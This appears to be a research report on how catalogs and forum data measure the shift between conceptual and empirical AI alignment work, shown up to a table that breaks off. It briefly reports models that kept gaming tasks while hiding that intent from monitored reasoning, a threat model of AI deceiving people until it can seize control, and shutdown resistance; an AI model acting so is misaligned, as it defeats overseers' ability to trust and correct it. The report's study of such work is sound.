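# What agenda catalogs and forum data show about conceptual and empirical work in AI alignment

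## What are these records, and what would they have to measure?

AI alignment researchers study how to make powerful AI systems act in accordance with human values and intentions. They work at AI companies, universities and small institutes, and many publish on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, as well as in journals and at conferences. Their records of the field include maps of it, reviews of which research is active, and the years of posts, topic labels and votes stored on the forums.

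Writers on the field's history often cite these records to support the claim that alignment began as a theoretical subject and became an experimental one. According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, researchers in the 2000s moved from speculation about future machines to more rigorous reasoning with decision theory (the study of rational choice) and Bayesianism (the treatment of probabilities as degrees of belief). Adam Shimi (2021) recalled in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on such theory, still made up nearly the whole field in 2014. In Shimi's judgement, experimental work had far more researchers, publications and prestige than theory by 2021.

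In *What just happened?*, the researcher Richard Ngo (2026) describes a "partial paradigm shift towards a more pragmatic and empirical approach" that he says began around when OpenAI was founded in 2015. Ngo traces much of it to the writings of Paul Christiano, who argued that developers might build human-level AI without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. If so, researchers could already study the relevant kind of system. Ngo calls the shift partial because he thinks Christiano never turned this idea into a defensible research strategy.

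These claims are all about the field's methodological mix, meaning the shares of conceptual and empirical work at a given time. Testing them requires deciding how to classify work as conceptual or empirical, and then what to count.

### Conceptual and empirical work

Conceptual work is research done by argument, definition or proof, without experiments on trained models. Empirical work is research whose main evidence comes from experiments on trained models or measurements of them.

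A theorem about agents is a fairly clear case of conceptual work. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked whether an agent that can reach many different goals must have learned how its environment works. They describe the environment by transition probabilities, where *P* is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Their agent can pursue goals of up to *n* successive steps, and its success rate is at least (1 − δ) times the best rate possible. The proof offers the agent a series of either-or goals. Because the agent is competent, its choice reveals which of the two options is more likely to succeed, and from enough such choices an observer can calculate an estimate of *P* whose error stays within

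$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an even chance (*P* = 0.5) and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 when *n* is 51 and at most 0.05 when *n* is 201. An agent that can plan further ahead must therefore have a more accurate model of its world. The result holds for any agent that meets the definition, however it was designed or trained. Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the whole environment and that its choices involve no randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), a follow-up, extends the theorem.

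Even this example doesn't perfectly fit the definition. Richens and colleagues also ran a short experiment, in which their method extracted accurate models from agents that fell well short of the theorem's assumptions. Few readers would call the paper empirical, since its main result is a theorem, but a compiler who applied "without experiments" strictly would have to leave it out.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, lists examples of empirical work. One is a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the experimenters trained against bad intentions in that written reasoning, the models kept gaming their tasks but stopped showing the intention. The finding rests on how the models behaved, which no argument from definitions could have settled.

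A paper from November 2026, *Beliefs in feedback*, fits neither class. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) list three theoretical contributions and three experimental ones. In the theoretical part, they model two agents as automata with hidden memory states, each taking the other's outputs as its inputs. They prove that any joint sequence of two signals could have come from such a pair. They also prove that an observer whose beliefs about the two agents start out independent can keep those beliefs separate from then on, which takes much less space. For example, if each agent has three hidden states and one of them has two possible actions, joint beliefs need 17 dimensions and separate beliefs need seven.

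Ehrlich and colleagues then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on sequences from such pairs. A simple linear readout of the network's internal activity recovered the beliefs about both agents almost perfectly (an R² of at least 0.992). When the researchers replaced the network's beliefs about one agent with beliefs from a different history, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the theory gives for the new beliefs. They used theorems to predict what to look for in the network and experiments to show that it was there, so one careful compiler could reasonably file the paper as conceptual work and another as empirical.

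Shimi expected some work to fall in the middle and did not think it mattered, because the purpose of the distinction was to help people talk about two clusters of research. It matters more to someone counting the research. Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked in the comments where to put software experiments that test new foundations for AI outside current machine learning. Shimi answered that the division applies to pieces of research and not to researchers, so the experiments are applied work and the rest of the same project is conceptual. That is reasonable, but a catalog (any list or map of alignment research that members of the community compile) rarely divides research that finely. Most catalogs count agendas, which are lines of research with shared aims or methods, and an agenda may include several teams and dozens of papers. Bensinger would have preferred a grid with two axes, one running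 from current to novel kinds of AI and the other from whiteboard work to code. Much of the talk about a shift from theory to experiment treats these two axes as one.

Carlsmith instead calls research conceptual if people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, without experiments or formal methods. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could check it against mathematics and observation. By the same reasoning, the theorem of Richens and colleagues would mostly not count either. Yet Carlsmith's own examples of conceptual alignment research include attempts to formalize agency and logical uncertainty, so some mathematical work still counts as conceptual.

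A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that ordinary experiments depend on conceptual work too. The commenter had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, roughly one millisecond and ten milliseconds. Repeating the measurements would not have resolved the conflict, because one of the two teams had in effect measured something else. Carlsmith replied that the definition concerns the tools for evaluating a result, not the kind of thinking that produced it. The objection still has some force against reading "empirical" in a catalog as "free of theory".

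Under Carlsmith's definition, work on a question can shift from conceptual to empirical as models improve and the question becomes testable. Scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to check directly, began with proposals that nobody could yet try out, and researchers later ran experiments on it. In a count by method, the early papers are conceptual and the later ones empirical, so the field's mix changes even though the question has stayed the same.

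### Three kinds of record

A landscape map sorts the field's organisations, people or research into areas, usually to orient newcomers or funders. Most maps show the field at one date, though some cover its history. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a recent historical map, assigns 323 dated events from 2005 to June 2026, such as foundings, grants and publications, to 18 research directions.

Periodic reviews list the agendas active in a given year. The main series, the Shallow Review, began with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (Leech and colleagues, 2023). A typical entry gives an agenda's aim, some of the people behind it, its funders, its outputs (the papers and posts it produced that year) and an estimate of its staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs).

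Forum data differ from both because no one compiled them as a survey. People post because they want readers or feedback, and the site stores each post's date, topic labels and votes. An analyst can count thousands of posts without relying on one compiler's sense of what is important, but the counts depend on the forums' rules.

### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is a public discussion site about human reasoning, AI and other subjects. The Alignment Forum is a smaller site for alignment researchers, and it grew out of a forum for one type of theory.

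MIRI opened that predecessor, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, in 2015 for work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents. In the discussion under *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), the organisers said they discouraged "non-technical philosophizing" and posts on general advances in machine learning. They would have welcomed a post on whether deep learning systems could learn human values, but not one on how well those systems performed at standard tasks. One commenter objected that theory and practice usually advance together, called the forum an ivory tower and declined to take part.

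In July 2018 the LessWrong team opened a test version of a replacement. They wanted a site that was easier to maintain and wider in scope, since agent foundations was, as they put it in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, "one particular paradigm" among several. The full launch followed on 29 October 2018. Oliver Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that the team had worked with MIRI to import everything from the old forum. Any count that reaches back before 2018 therefore includes posts from a site that excluded most machine learning, so a later rise in empirical posts partly reflects broader admission rules.

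Only about 50 to 100 members can post to the Forum without review, according to its 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Membership usually requires several existing members to be excited about a person's work, and a professional job in alignment is not enough. Others can submit a post for review, which the team made easier in August 2021, or publish on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promotes the post to the Forum. By the Forum's third birthday, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts.

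The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share one database. Every Forum post automatically appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post appears on the Forum only if it is promoted. The Forum's posts are therefore a selected subset of LessWrong's, and adding the two totals counts them twice.

A post's karma is its vote score, and votes differ in weight. As jimrandomh and other LessWrong contributors explain, a user with no karma adds one point with an ordinary vote. A strong vote adds six points from a user with 1,000 karma and 16 from a user with 500,000, so people whose own writing has scored well have more influence on later scores. The Forum keeps a separate score, which only members and people with promoted content can affect. A high score shows that these voters liked a post, which is some evidence of interest but very little evidence of how much research of that kind exists.

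Tags are topic labels that any user can attach to any post. Other users vote on whether a tag fits, with the same weights as for karma, and the post keeps the tag as long as the total is positive. LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ* asks users not to apply every tag that might fit, and suggests leaving out weak or marginal posts. It also warns that a tag's use can drift away from its description, because many people apply tags without reading what they mean. A tag count is therefore the number of posts that someone thought worth filing under a topic. It does not show which methods the posts use, since a theorem and an experiment can both be tagged "interpretability".

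### Share, volume and the unit counted

Suppose researchers publish 20 conceptual and 20 empirical papers in one year, and 30 conceptual and 170 empirical papers some years later. The conceptual share has fallen from 50% to 15%, although the number of conceptual papers has grown by half. The field has moved towards experiments without giving up on theory, but a chart of percentages would also fit a field that had given up on theory.

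Something close to this happens in *A genealogy of AI safety*, where the share of events in "foundations and strategy" falls from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The first period has nine events in total and the last has 82, so the number in this category only drops from about six to five. Because the first period covers nine years and the last only two and a half, the yearly rate roughly tripled. Even that rise may not be real, because the author searched recent years in much more detail and warns that the counts reflect how much was collected. The events are also an odd stand-in for research, since every one of them up to 2012 is the founding of an organisation.

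The choice of unit can change the answer as much as the choice between share and volume. If five conceptual agendas have two people each and five empirical agendas have 38 each, conceptual work makes up half of the agendas and 5% of the people. Entries in the catalogs differ in size even more. Leech and colleagues estimated about 1,000 FTEs for one entry, the training methods that AI companies use to shape their models' output, and one FTE for another, an attempt to work out how the brain produces social instincts. The reviewers added that the larger one was "not really an agenda", and a count of people depends heavily on whether that entry is included.

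Counting outputs and posts favours whoever publishes often. Participants in a MIRI summer programme spent the day the Alignment Forum's beta opened writing up their ideas for it, and readers of the beta announcement asked why there were suddenly so many posts. A monthly count would record that exercise as a surge of activity.

Funding has the opposite weakness, because a single decision can outweigh everything else. The funder Open Philanthropy gave $43.2 million to technical safety in 2017, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, and $30 million of that was one grant to OpenAI. Funding and paper counts can also give different results. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, received only about $1 million in recorded grants, but *A genealogy of AI safety* calculates that it attracted about 37 times the research attention that amount would predict.

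To show how conceptual and empirical work in AI alignment have changed, a record would have to cover the field equally well at two dates, sort the work by the same rule both times, and report counts as well as percentages, using the same unit throughout.

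## What do landscape maps and the overviews written before 2023 show?

None of the records compiled before 2023 meets all of those conditions. A yearly review for donors by a forum user who writes as Larks comes closest, because the same person produced all six editions, from 2016 to 2021. The others are a newsletter and review by the researcher Rohin Shah, a bibliography, and two overviews of the field's research. The compilers had different purposes, which often determined what kind of research they included.

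### A yearly review for donors

Larks wrote the review to help people choose between AI safety organisations that needed money, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health charities. For each organisation, Larks describes some of the year's research, gives an opinion of it and compares the output with the budget. Larks is assessing the organisations, and uses papers mainly as evidence of what each one did with its money.

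Some readers also used the series to follow the research. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* praises Larks for drawing "coherent theses on how AI alignment research is evolving" from so many summaries. But because the reviews were written to advise donors, they are biased in two ways as evidence about the field's methods.

Larks gave extra credit to papers that mainstream researchers were unlikely to write, because a donation achieves little if the work would have happened anyway. MIRI's theorems did very well by this criterion in 2016. When MIRI announced that it would spend more time on machine learning, Larks thought this was possibly a mistake, partly because mainstream researchers could do such work themselves. The criterion puts experiments on ordinary machine learning systems at a disadvantage, however good they are.

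The other bias is against companies. By 2021 Larks thought that more and more of the best work came from AI companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which small donors could not help. The 2021 edition describes three pieces of research under OpenAI, three under DeepMind and twelve under the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Larks warned that even those twelve were a small sample of CHAI's output. Anthropic's first publication missed the cut-off by one day. Larks planned to cover it the next year, but the 2021 edition was the last.

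### The first and last editions compared

The field in these reviews grew from 11 research and outreach organisations with separate entries in the 2016 edition to 23 in the 2021 edition, not counting funders and support groups. Much of the growth was outside technical alignment. In 2021 Larks labelled 109 pieces of research by topic, 46 of them as policy, strategy or forecasting.

The count below compares methods. It leaves out that material and general research agendas, and covers the technical papers and posts that Larks discusses by title. For 2021, the technical entries are those with any of eight of Larks's labels: agent foundations, amplification, game theory, interpretability, inverse reinforcement learning (inferring goals from behaviour), obstruction, robustness and value learning. Each entry is classed as conceptual or empirical by its main result, so a theorem with a small experiment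 attached would be conceptual. Studies of people, literature reviews and announcements of prizes or competitions are classed as neither.

| Edition | Conceptual | Empirical | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| 2021 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| 2021, without blog and forum posts | 8 | 9 | 2 | 19 |

*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper from MIRI, is a typical conceptual entry. It is about how to hold sensible degrees of belief in mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. It treats those beliefs as prices in a market for bets on the statements, and requires that no trader be able to exploit the prices very much. Many other desirable properties follow from that one requirement.

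The conceptual work of 2021 is often similar in style. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that people care about *N* features of the world but give an AI system a goal that includes only *M* of them. Because resources are limited, the system sacrifices the features that its goal leaves out.

The 2016 text contains nothing like the empirical entries of 2021. In *Curve Circuits*, OpenAI researchers studied the part of an image-recognition network that detects curves. They worked out what individual neurons responded to, described the network's method in English and then rebuilt most of it by hand from the description. Another project trained game-playing agents that stayed competent in new surroundings but pursued the wrong goal.

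The conceptual share falls from 83% to 50%, but the number of conceptual entries stays at 15. On these figures, researchers added empirical work without replacing conceptual work.

But the two editions had different entry rules. In 2016 Larks favored published articles over blog posts, while by 2021 the review included many posts. Seven of the 15 conceptual entries for 2021 are posts or web pages, compared with one of the ten empirical entries. The last row of the table excludes posts and web pages, which makes it the fairer comparison with 2016. In that row, the conceptual share is 42%, and the number of conceptual papers has nearly halved.

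MIRI accounts for that entire drop. It produced or helped to produce eight of the 15 conceptual papers in the 2016 edition and only one of the eight in 2021, while everyone else wrote seven in each edition. MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research by default, although its yearly spending rose from about $1.75 million to about $7.5 million over the same period. The unpublished research was not all theoretical. MIRI also employed engineers on projects that it had begun in 2017, and most of those engineers left after it decided in late 2020 to wind the projects down. Because the drop in the totals came from one organisation's change in publication policy, it is not evidence that alignment researchers had lost interest in theory.

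The zero for 2016 is also too low. Larks did not have time to review all the research funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the institute's entry names only one paper. The reference list includes papers on detecting anomalies, on learning to interpret sentences and on robots that describe their own routes, some of them experimental. Larks wrote about the theoretical work and did not mention these papers in the main text.

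The 2021 count also depends on which labels are included. Seven more pieces based on trained models are filed elsewhere, including a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, which Larks labelled "other", and experiments in writing disinformation with the language model GPT-3, which are under policy. Adding all seven would give 17 empirical entries, two more than the conceptual ones, but this correction would be lopsided because the same labels cover many essays and arguments that are conceptual in the broad sense.

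Larks's favourites changed less than the totals. Larks judged the five most valuable papers of 2016 to be four pieces of theory and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda from Google and elsewhere. Of the five works Larks called excellent in 2021, two were mathematical, one was an argument about research strategy, one was about competition law, and only *Curve Circuits* was an experiment on a trained model. Larks's taste stayed fairly theoretical, so the rise in empirical entries probably reflects a real change in what organisations were publishing, though the size of that change is much less certain.

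### Entry rules that decide the mix

Shah, a PhD student at CHAI best known for the weekly Alignment Newsletter on new research, wrote *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*. The review covers public work from 2019 and some from 2018, organised by topic. One topic is the basic case for AI risk, including whether very capable systems that pursue goals would produce outcomes that normal engineering could not handle. The short version covers what people were discussing without going into what they said.

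Shah mostly chose articles with some conceptual insight, and left out or only linked to papers whose main contribution was a better score on some measure. He barely covered interpretability or adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) because he had not been following those areas. A talk he gave on the same two years was also a survey of "conceptual progress". Shah's selection nearly guarantees that a count of the review's entries by method would show a conceptual majority. The review is good evidence of which ideas people were debating, but not of how many people were running experiments.

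When Larks's 2020 edition came out, Shah wrote that it was a stark reminder of how much research his newsletter left out.

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel aimed to be more complete in the bibliography they released in 2020. They intended it to help donors assess organisations and to serve as a base for later literature reviews, and researchers later reused it in a machine analysis. It lists about 360 papers from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with a safety focus, and the compilers tried to include nearly all such papers. It also lists about 570 other items, covering earlier years, other organisations and less formal writing, with many gaps.

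Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if it was motivated by the safety of "transformative" AI, roughly AI powerful enough to reshape society, and contributed something substantial to it. They excluded papers that someone would probably have written without that concern. Otherwise they would have had to include every paper on adversarial examples, most of which were written for more ordinary reasons. This test is close to the one Larks used for donations, and it has a similar effect. People have many other reasons to make image classifiers more reliable, so a paper on that is more likely to fail the test than one on how an idealized agent should reason about its own successor, which people have few other reasons to write.

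The researcher Jacob Steinhardt objected in the comments that the rule depended too much on who wrote a paper. The bibliography included a paper on robust image recognition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with co-authors at DeepMind, but left out another Hendrycks paper from the same year that had no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations. Steinhardt also suspected that if a few people at MIRI had worked on verification, which means proving that a neural network will behave within set limits, their papers would have been included, while similar work by academics might not have been. Riedel agreed that this was possible, partly because MIRI would have explained the connection to advanced AI.

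Riedel replied mainly that the compilers found papers by asking organisations for lists and searching existing review articles because they knew no other method that turned up as many papers per hour. Riedel was also inclined to drop most of the robustness papers, including DeepMind's, for consistency. Dropping them would have made the rule fairer to academics and left less empirical work in the bibliography.

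Riedel and Deibel divided papers into technical safety, which covers the design and understanding of AI systems, and "meta" safety, which covers forecasting, governance and strategy. They did not sort papers by method. The technical class includes both work on robustness and philosophical puzzles about rational choice, so it combines much of the conceptual and empirical work that this report compares.

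The trend from 2019 to 2020 depends on whose work is counted and in what format. Formal technical papers from the safety organisations fell from 73 to 50, a drop the compilers could not explain. Papers from all sources fell only from 92 to 82, which implies that papers with no link to a safety organisation rose from 19 to 32. With blog posts and other web content included, the total rose from 125 to 161.

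The bibliography lists a paper under the year of its preprint, then moves it to a later year when a journal publishes it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper available since at least 2017, appears under 2020 for this reason. The figures for a year can therefore change long after it ends, and a conceptual paper that spends years in review may look like new work. This practice should have made the latest year look busier, which makes the drop more puzzling. Slow reporting may explain part of the drop, because recent papers take time to reach an organisation's publication list, but papers on meta safety showed no similar fall.

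### Guides organised by ideas

*An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, a long 2021 draft by Neel Nanda, is for people who already think AI alignment might matter but do not know what its researchers do all day. The field confused Nanda at first, and asking why researchers did what they did helped most. The draft therefore sorts research by its motivation, which serves these readers better than a list of organisations or papers would.

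The draft divides alignment work into five broad approaches. Three of them have three parts each, so there are 11 entries in all:

- *Threat models*, or accounts of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. An AI system might deceive people until it is strong enough to take control. Many systems might pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as economic output. Or people and AI systems might fail to cooperate.
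- *Agendas for building safe AI*. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person breaks up hard tasks with help from many copies of a weak system, and a new system learns to imitate the result; the cycle then repeats. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge. In assistance games, an AI system is unsure what people want and infers it from their behaviour.
- *Approaches that look useful in many scenarios*: interpretability, robustness and forecasting.
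- *Deconfusion*, which means clarifying ideas such as intelligence and values.
- *Field-building*, or getting more people to work on the problem.

By the rule used in the Larks count, interpretability and robustness are empirical entries and deconfusion is conceptual. The other eight fit neither class. A threat model can motivate an essay, a theorem or an experiment, and Nanda describes the agendas as confusions to explore and assumptions to test. Counting only the three clear cases would make the field two-thirds empirical, but a list of motives doesn't support that conclusion.

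Giving each entry equal space also hides how resources were divided. Nanda told a reader who asked about this that much of the safety work at AI companies involved aligning large language models, mostly by training them on people's judgements of their output. That work took a great deal of money, computing power and engineers' time. Nanda thought that most of the remaining areas were fairly small, apart from the groups at MIRI and CHAI. In the overview, the language model work belongs mostly under the threat model about measurable stand-ins, so a large body of experiments falls within an entry that reads like an argument about the future.

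Nanda published a short version and a few parts of the rest, then marked the long draft as abandoned and "extremely out of date". Newcomers can still find the draft, and it is useful for learning what the ideas were in 2021. There is no second edition to show what has changed since.

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, used a format much closer to a census. Their summary table gives each group's target problem, its approach, its rough number of people and often when it began. Three rows show what this adds:

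| Group or approach | What it was doing | Size | By the rule above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | Seeking theorems about the concepts that AI systems come to use | About 2 FTE | Conceptual |
| Team Shard | Finding patterns in the values that training produces, then deriving rules from them | About 4 to 6 people | Mixed |
| Truthful AI | Creating standards and datasets to test whether models tell the truth | About 10 people on one project | Mainly empirical |

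Each method accounts for one of the three rows, but the empirical project has about five times as many people as the conceptual one. The comparison is rough because one figure is in full-time equivalents and the other counts people who may have worked on the project only part-time. Three rows are too few to establish the mix for the whole field, but they show why a reader needs the size column.

Larsen and Lifland list the overviews by Larks and Nanda among their predecessors, and Nanda's draft recommends Shah's review. Riedel also commented on Larks's 2016 edition before it came out, and Larks did the same for the bibliography. Building on earlier work is sensible, but these overlaps make the records less independent. When several catalogs include the same theoretical work, one reason may be that their compilers read the same lists. Leech and colleagues later took over the yearly format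 with the Shallow Reviews, but said that, unlike Larks, they were not mainly trying to direct donations.

### A map of organisations

The AI Safety Map charts the field by group and project. *AI safety interventions*, a list of research directions and reading, dates the map to 2024 and recommends it as an overview of the whole ecosystem. A map like this suits someone looking for an employer, a funder or a course, who has little need to know how a group divides its time between proofs and experiments.

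An organisation is too large a unit for a count of methods. Larks's 2021 edition lists twelve pieces of research under CHAI. By the rule used above, three are conceptual, five are empirical and two are neither. The other two, a general overview and an essay on how competition between AI systems could end badly, are not counted. A map would put all twelve under one name. Placing CHAI in an empirical region would misclassify the three conceptual pieces, and placing it in a conceptual region would misclassify the five empirical ones.

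Changes over time are just as hard to see. MIRI would have had one marker on a map in both 2016 and 2021, although in between it went from publishing much of the field's theory to keeping most of its research private. New markers are also hard to interpret. Redwood Research, which began public alignment research in 2021, and the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded that year, each add one organisation to the total. But Redwood did empirical work, testing ideas on working language models, while the Alignment Research Center was then publishing mostly conceptual posts. To learn about methods, a reader would have to look up what each group published and count papers instead of organisations.

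### Later catalogs by one person

Individuals kept publishing their own catalogs after the Shallow Reviews began. In 2025 a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI divided technical safety research into 27 topics in seven areas, and warned that the list leaned towards areas the researcher knew best. Agent foundations, one of the main subjects of Larks's first edition, is one of the 27 topics, in the same area as formal verification, program synthesis and other mathematical approaches. Topics such as benchmarking, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) and monitoring a model while it runs are listed separately.

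Agent foundations had five of the 30 technical entries (17%) in Larks's 2021 edition and one of the 27 topics (4%) in the later taxonomy. This difference doesn't establish a decline, because the first figure counts papers and the second counts headings, and the compiler could have changed the second by splitting or merging topics. The taxonomy does show that by 2025 a researcher could divide experimental work into many distinct specialties, which is some evidence of growth but doesn't show how much there was.

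Corm (2026), in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, describes a much larger record. Corm, a former quantitative trader new to the field, built it to search for papers and datasets. The AI model Claude first found about 350 papers, partly from existing lists, and Corm then gathered roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them. Claude picked out about 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety, read them, and added summaries and tags. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers.

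That is about eleven times the 360 papers that form the core of the bibliography by Riedel and Deibel. Real growth in the field must explain part of the difference, and the inclusion rules also explain part of it. Riedel and Deibel concentrated on 17 organisations and asked whether concern about advanced AI had motivated each paper. Corm relied on citations and on Claude's judgement of the subject, so an academic paper could be included regardless of why it was written or where its authors worked. Corm thinks that most of the papers are not substantive and that academics wrote many of them to advance their careers. Riedel and Deibel's test of motive would often have excluded such papers.

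Corm also warns that the method under-represents blog posts and other work outside the usual paper archives, favours research close to the original 350 papers, and misses more work from 2020 and 2021 than from later years. A comparison of the two databases could show a large move towards experiments even if researchers in the original 17 organisations had not changed their methods.

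## What mix of methods do the Shallow Reviews of 2023 to 2025 show?

The three Shallow Reviews by Leech and colleagues all count agendas, which makes them easier to compare than most of the earlier catalogs. In the 2025 edition, theory accounts for only about 8% of the outputs, 12% of the agendas and probably less than a tenth of the people. It is much harder to say whether that share has fallen since 2023, because the reviewers searched more widely each year and redrew their categories.

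### How the reviewers made the three editions

The 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, was mainly an index. The reviewers put each piece of work under one heading and often entered a question mark instead of a staff estimate. They remarked beside the theory heading that theory "used to be all we could do", which is the usual claim about the field's history, but offered no evidence for it.

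*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) builds on the previous list, with about an hour spent on each entry. The reviewers collected every post on the Alignment Forum and reviewed the top 100 by karma and novelty, so Forum voters had some influence on the catalog's contents. They also searched conferences and the preprint server arXiv for work that never reached the forums. Their stated rule for including an item was "vibes", meaning whether it seemed relevant to them.

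The reviewers put much more work into Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which covers the year to 30 November 2025. Arb is a research consultancy that Leech co-founded. The team spent about two hours on each of the 74 agendas, or roughly 150 hours in total. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* (2025) lists what they searched: preprints that mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, every Alignment Forum post and every LessWrong post filed under AI. They also used other people's reading lists, conference pages and a year of Twitter.

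The 2025 edition started from about 3,300 candidate links. The team collected about 300 by hand before deciding to use language models, which then gathered pages, extracted details such as authors, filtered out irrelevant items and suggested an agenda for the rest. The models systematically missed things, so people went through the filtered links again and reclassified them. The team also asked a model to build new categories from the papers and tried automatic clustering, but rejected both results. People therefore chose the final categories, although most of them saw only links that a model had selected.

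Ten of the team's friends who work in AI safety read the 80-page draft, and the team then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. Readers also corrected the published versions. Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts, pointed out that the 2024 edition had dropped an agenda listed the year before, and the team restored it. Alex Altair, who works on the mathematics of agents, corrected the number of people in another entry. Such corrections improve the catalog, but whether it includes a one-person agenda may depend on that person reading the post and commenting.

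The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360 in 2025, so a more thorough search would account for the other 440 or so. The reviewers also attribute the increase to a more thorough search and growth in the field.

No 2026 edition of the Shallow Review seems to have appeared by 5 December 2026. The 2025 edition appeared on LessWrong on 17 December 2025, so a 2026 edition could still follow.

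### Outputs in 2025

The 2025 edition gives the number of outputs under each agenda. Added up by top-level section, they come to 772:

| Section | Agendas | Outputs | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| White-box safety | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Multi-agent first | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Make AI solve it | 5 | 25 | 3% |
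| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 2% |
| Total | 74 | 772 | 100% |

Black-box work changes or studies what a model does, usually through training, prompts or monitoring. White-box work is interpretability. Evaluations test models for abilities or tendencies, such as deceiving users. The multi-agent section covers systems of many AIs and people. "Make AI solve it" covers using AI to supervise AI, and "safety by construction" covers designs meant to give some assurance of safety.

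The table omits 54 outputs in separate lists for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta because many of them also appear under an agenda. Adding them would bring the total to 826 and leave the theory share at 8%.

A few large agendas account for much of the difference in output between theory and the other sections. Red-teaming has 57 outputs, nearly as many as the whole theory section. Sparse coding, a method for splitting a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret, has 44. The largest theory agendas have ten each. One of these covers attempts to prove what powerful AI systems will tend to do, and includes Elliott Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. Thornley proposes designing agents that have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, which would leave them with little reason to resist.

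The same item can appear more than once. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* is listed under three agendas and in the company's own list. A safety argument based on debate between AI systems appears in the theory, black-box and "make AI solve it" sections. These repeats barely affect the theory share. If one in ten of the outputs outside theory were a repeat and none of the theory outputs were, the share would rise from 8.4% to 9.3%.

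A larger problem is that the sections are organized by subject, so plenty of conceptual work falls outside the theory section. The black-box section lists 22 outputs for control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Judging by their titles, about ten are essays, formal analyses or sketches of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). The agenda on the characters that language models adopt includes *the void*, a long essay by the blogger nostalgebraist. A philosophical paper by David Chalmers is listed under interpretability, and a theorem about reward functions is listed under reinforcement learning.

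Some items in the theory section are partly empirical. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, listed under natural abstractions, draws on measurements of many trained networks to argue that they come to represent the world in similar ways. But there seems to be more conceptual work outside the theory section than empirical work inside it. If all the outputs in the multi-agent and safety-by-construction sections counted as conceptual, the share would be 18%. That overcounts those two sections, which include software tools and tests of language models, but it still leaves out the essays on control and character. As a measure of conceptual work in the report's sense, 8% is therefore best treated as a low estimate. The true share could be twice as high, and empirical work would still be a large majority.

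### What the approach labels mean

Since 2024 the reviewers have also labelled agendas by approach. They took the idea from a three-by-three grid by Richard Ngo. One side of the grid is the kind of work, and the other is how difficult the researchers expect alignment to be. Ngo's grid had three kinds of work and the reviewers added a fourth, maths/philosophy. Their definitions are short:

- *Engineering* means iterating over a model's outputs, as companies do when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers.
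- *Behavioural* means understanding how inputs relate to outputs.
- *Cognitive* means understanding the algorithms that produce the outputs.
- *Maths/philosophy* means providing concepts for the other three.

These labels do not work well as a count of methods. "Cognitive" describes what researchers want to understand, and they can pursue that with an experiment or a proof. In the 2024 edition, it applies to sparse coding, where researchers train extra networks to analyse the activity of a language model. It also applies to the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents. That agenda's outputs that year included *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* and other pure theory. Natural abstractions has the same label, although John Wentworth and David Lorell were mostly proving results about when two minds will form the same concepts.

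The table shows the labels on the 56 agendas that had one in 2024, and on 40 of the 74 agendas in the 2025 edition:

| Label | 2024 | 2025 (partial) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering only | 8 | 11 |
| Behavioural only | 7 | 6 |
| Cognitive only | 20 | 10 |
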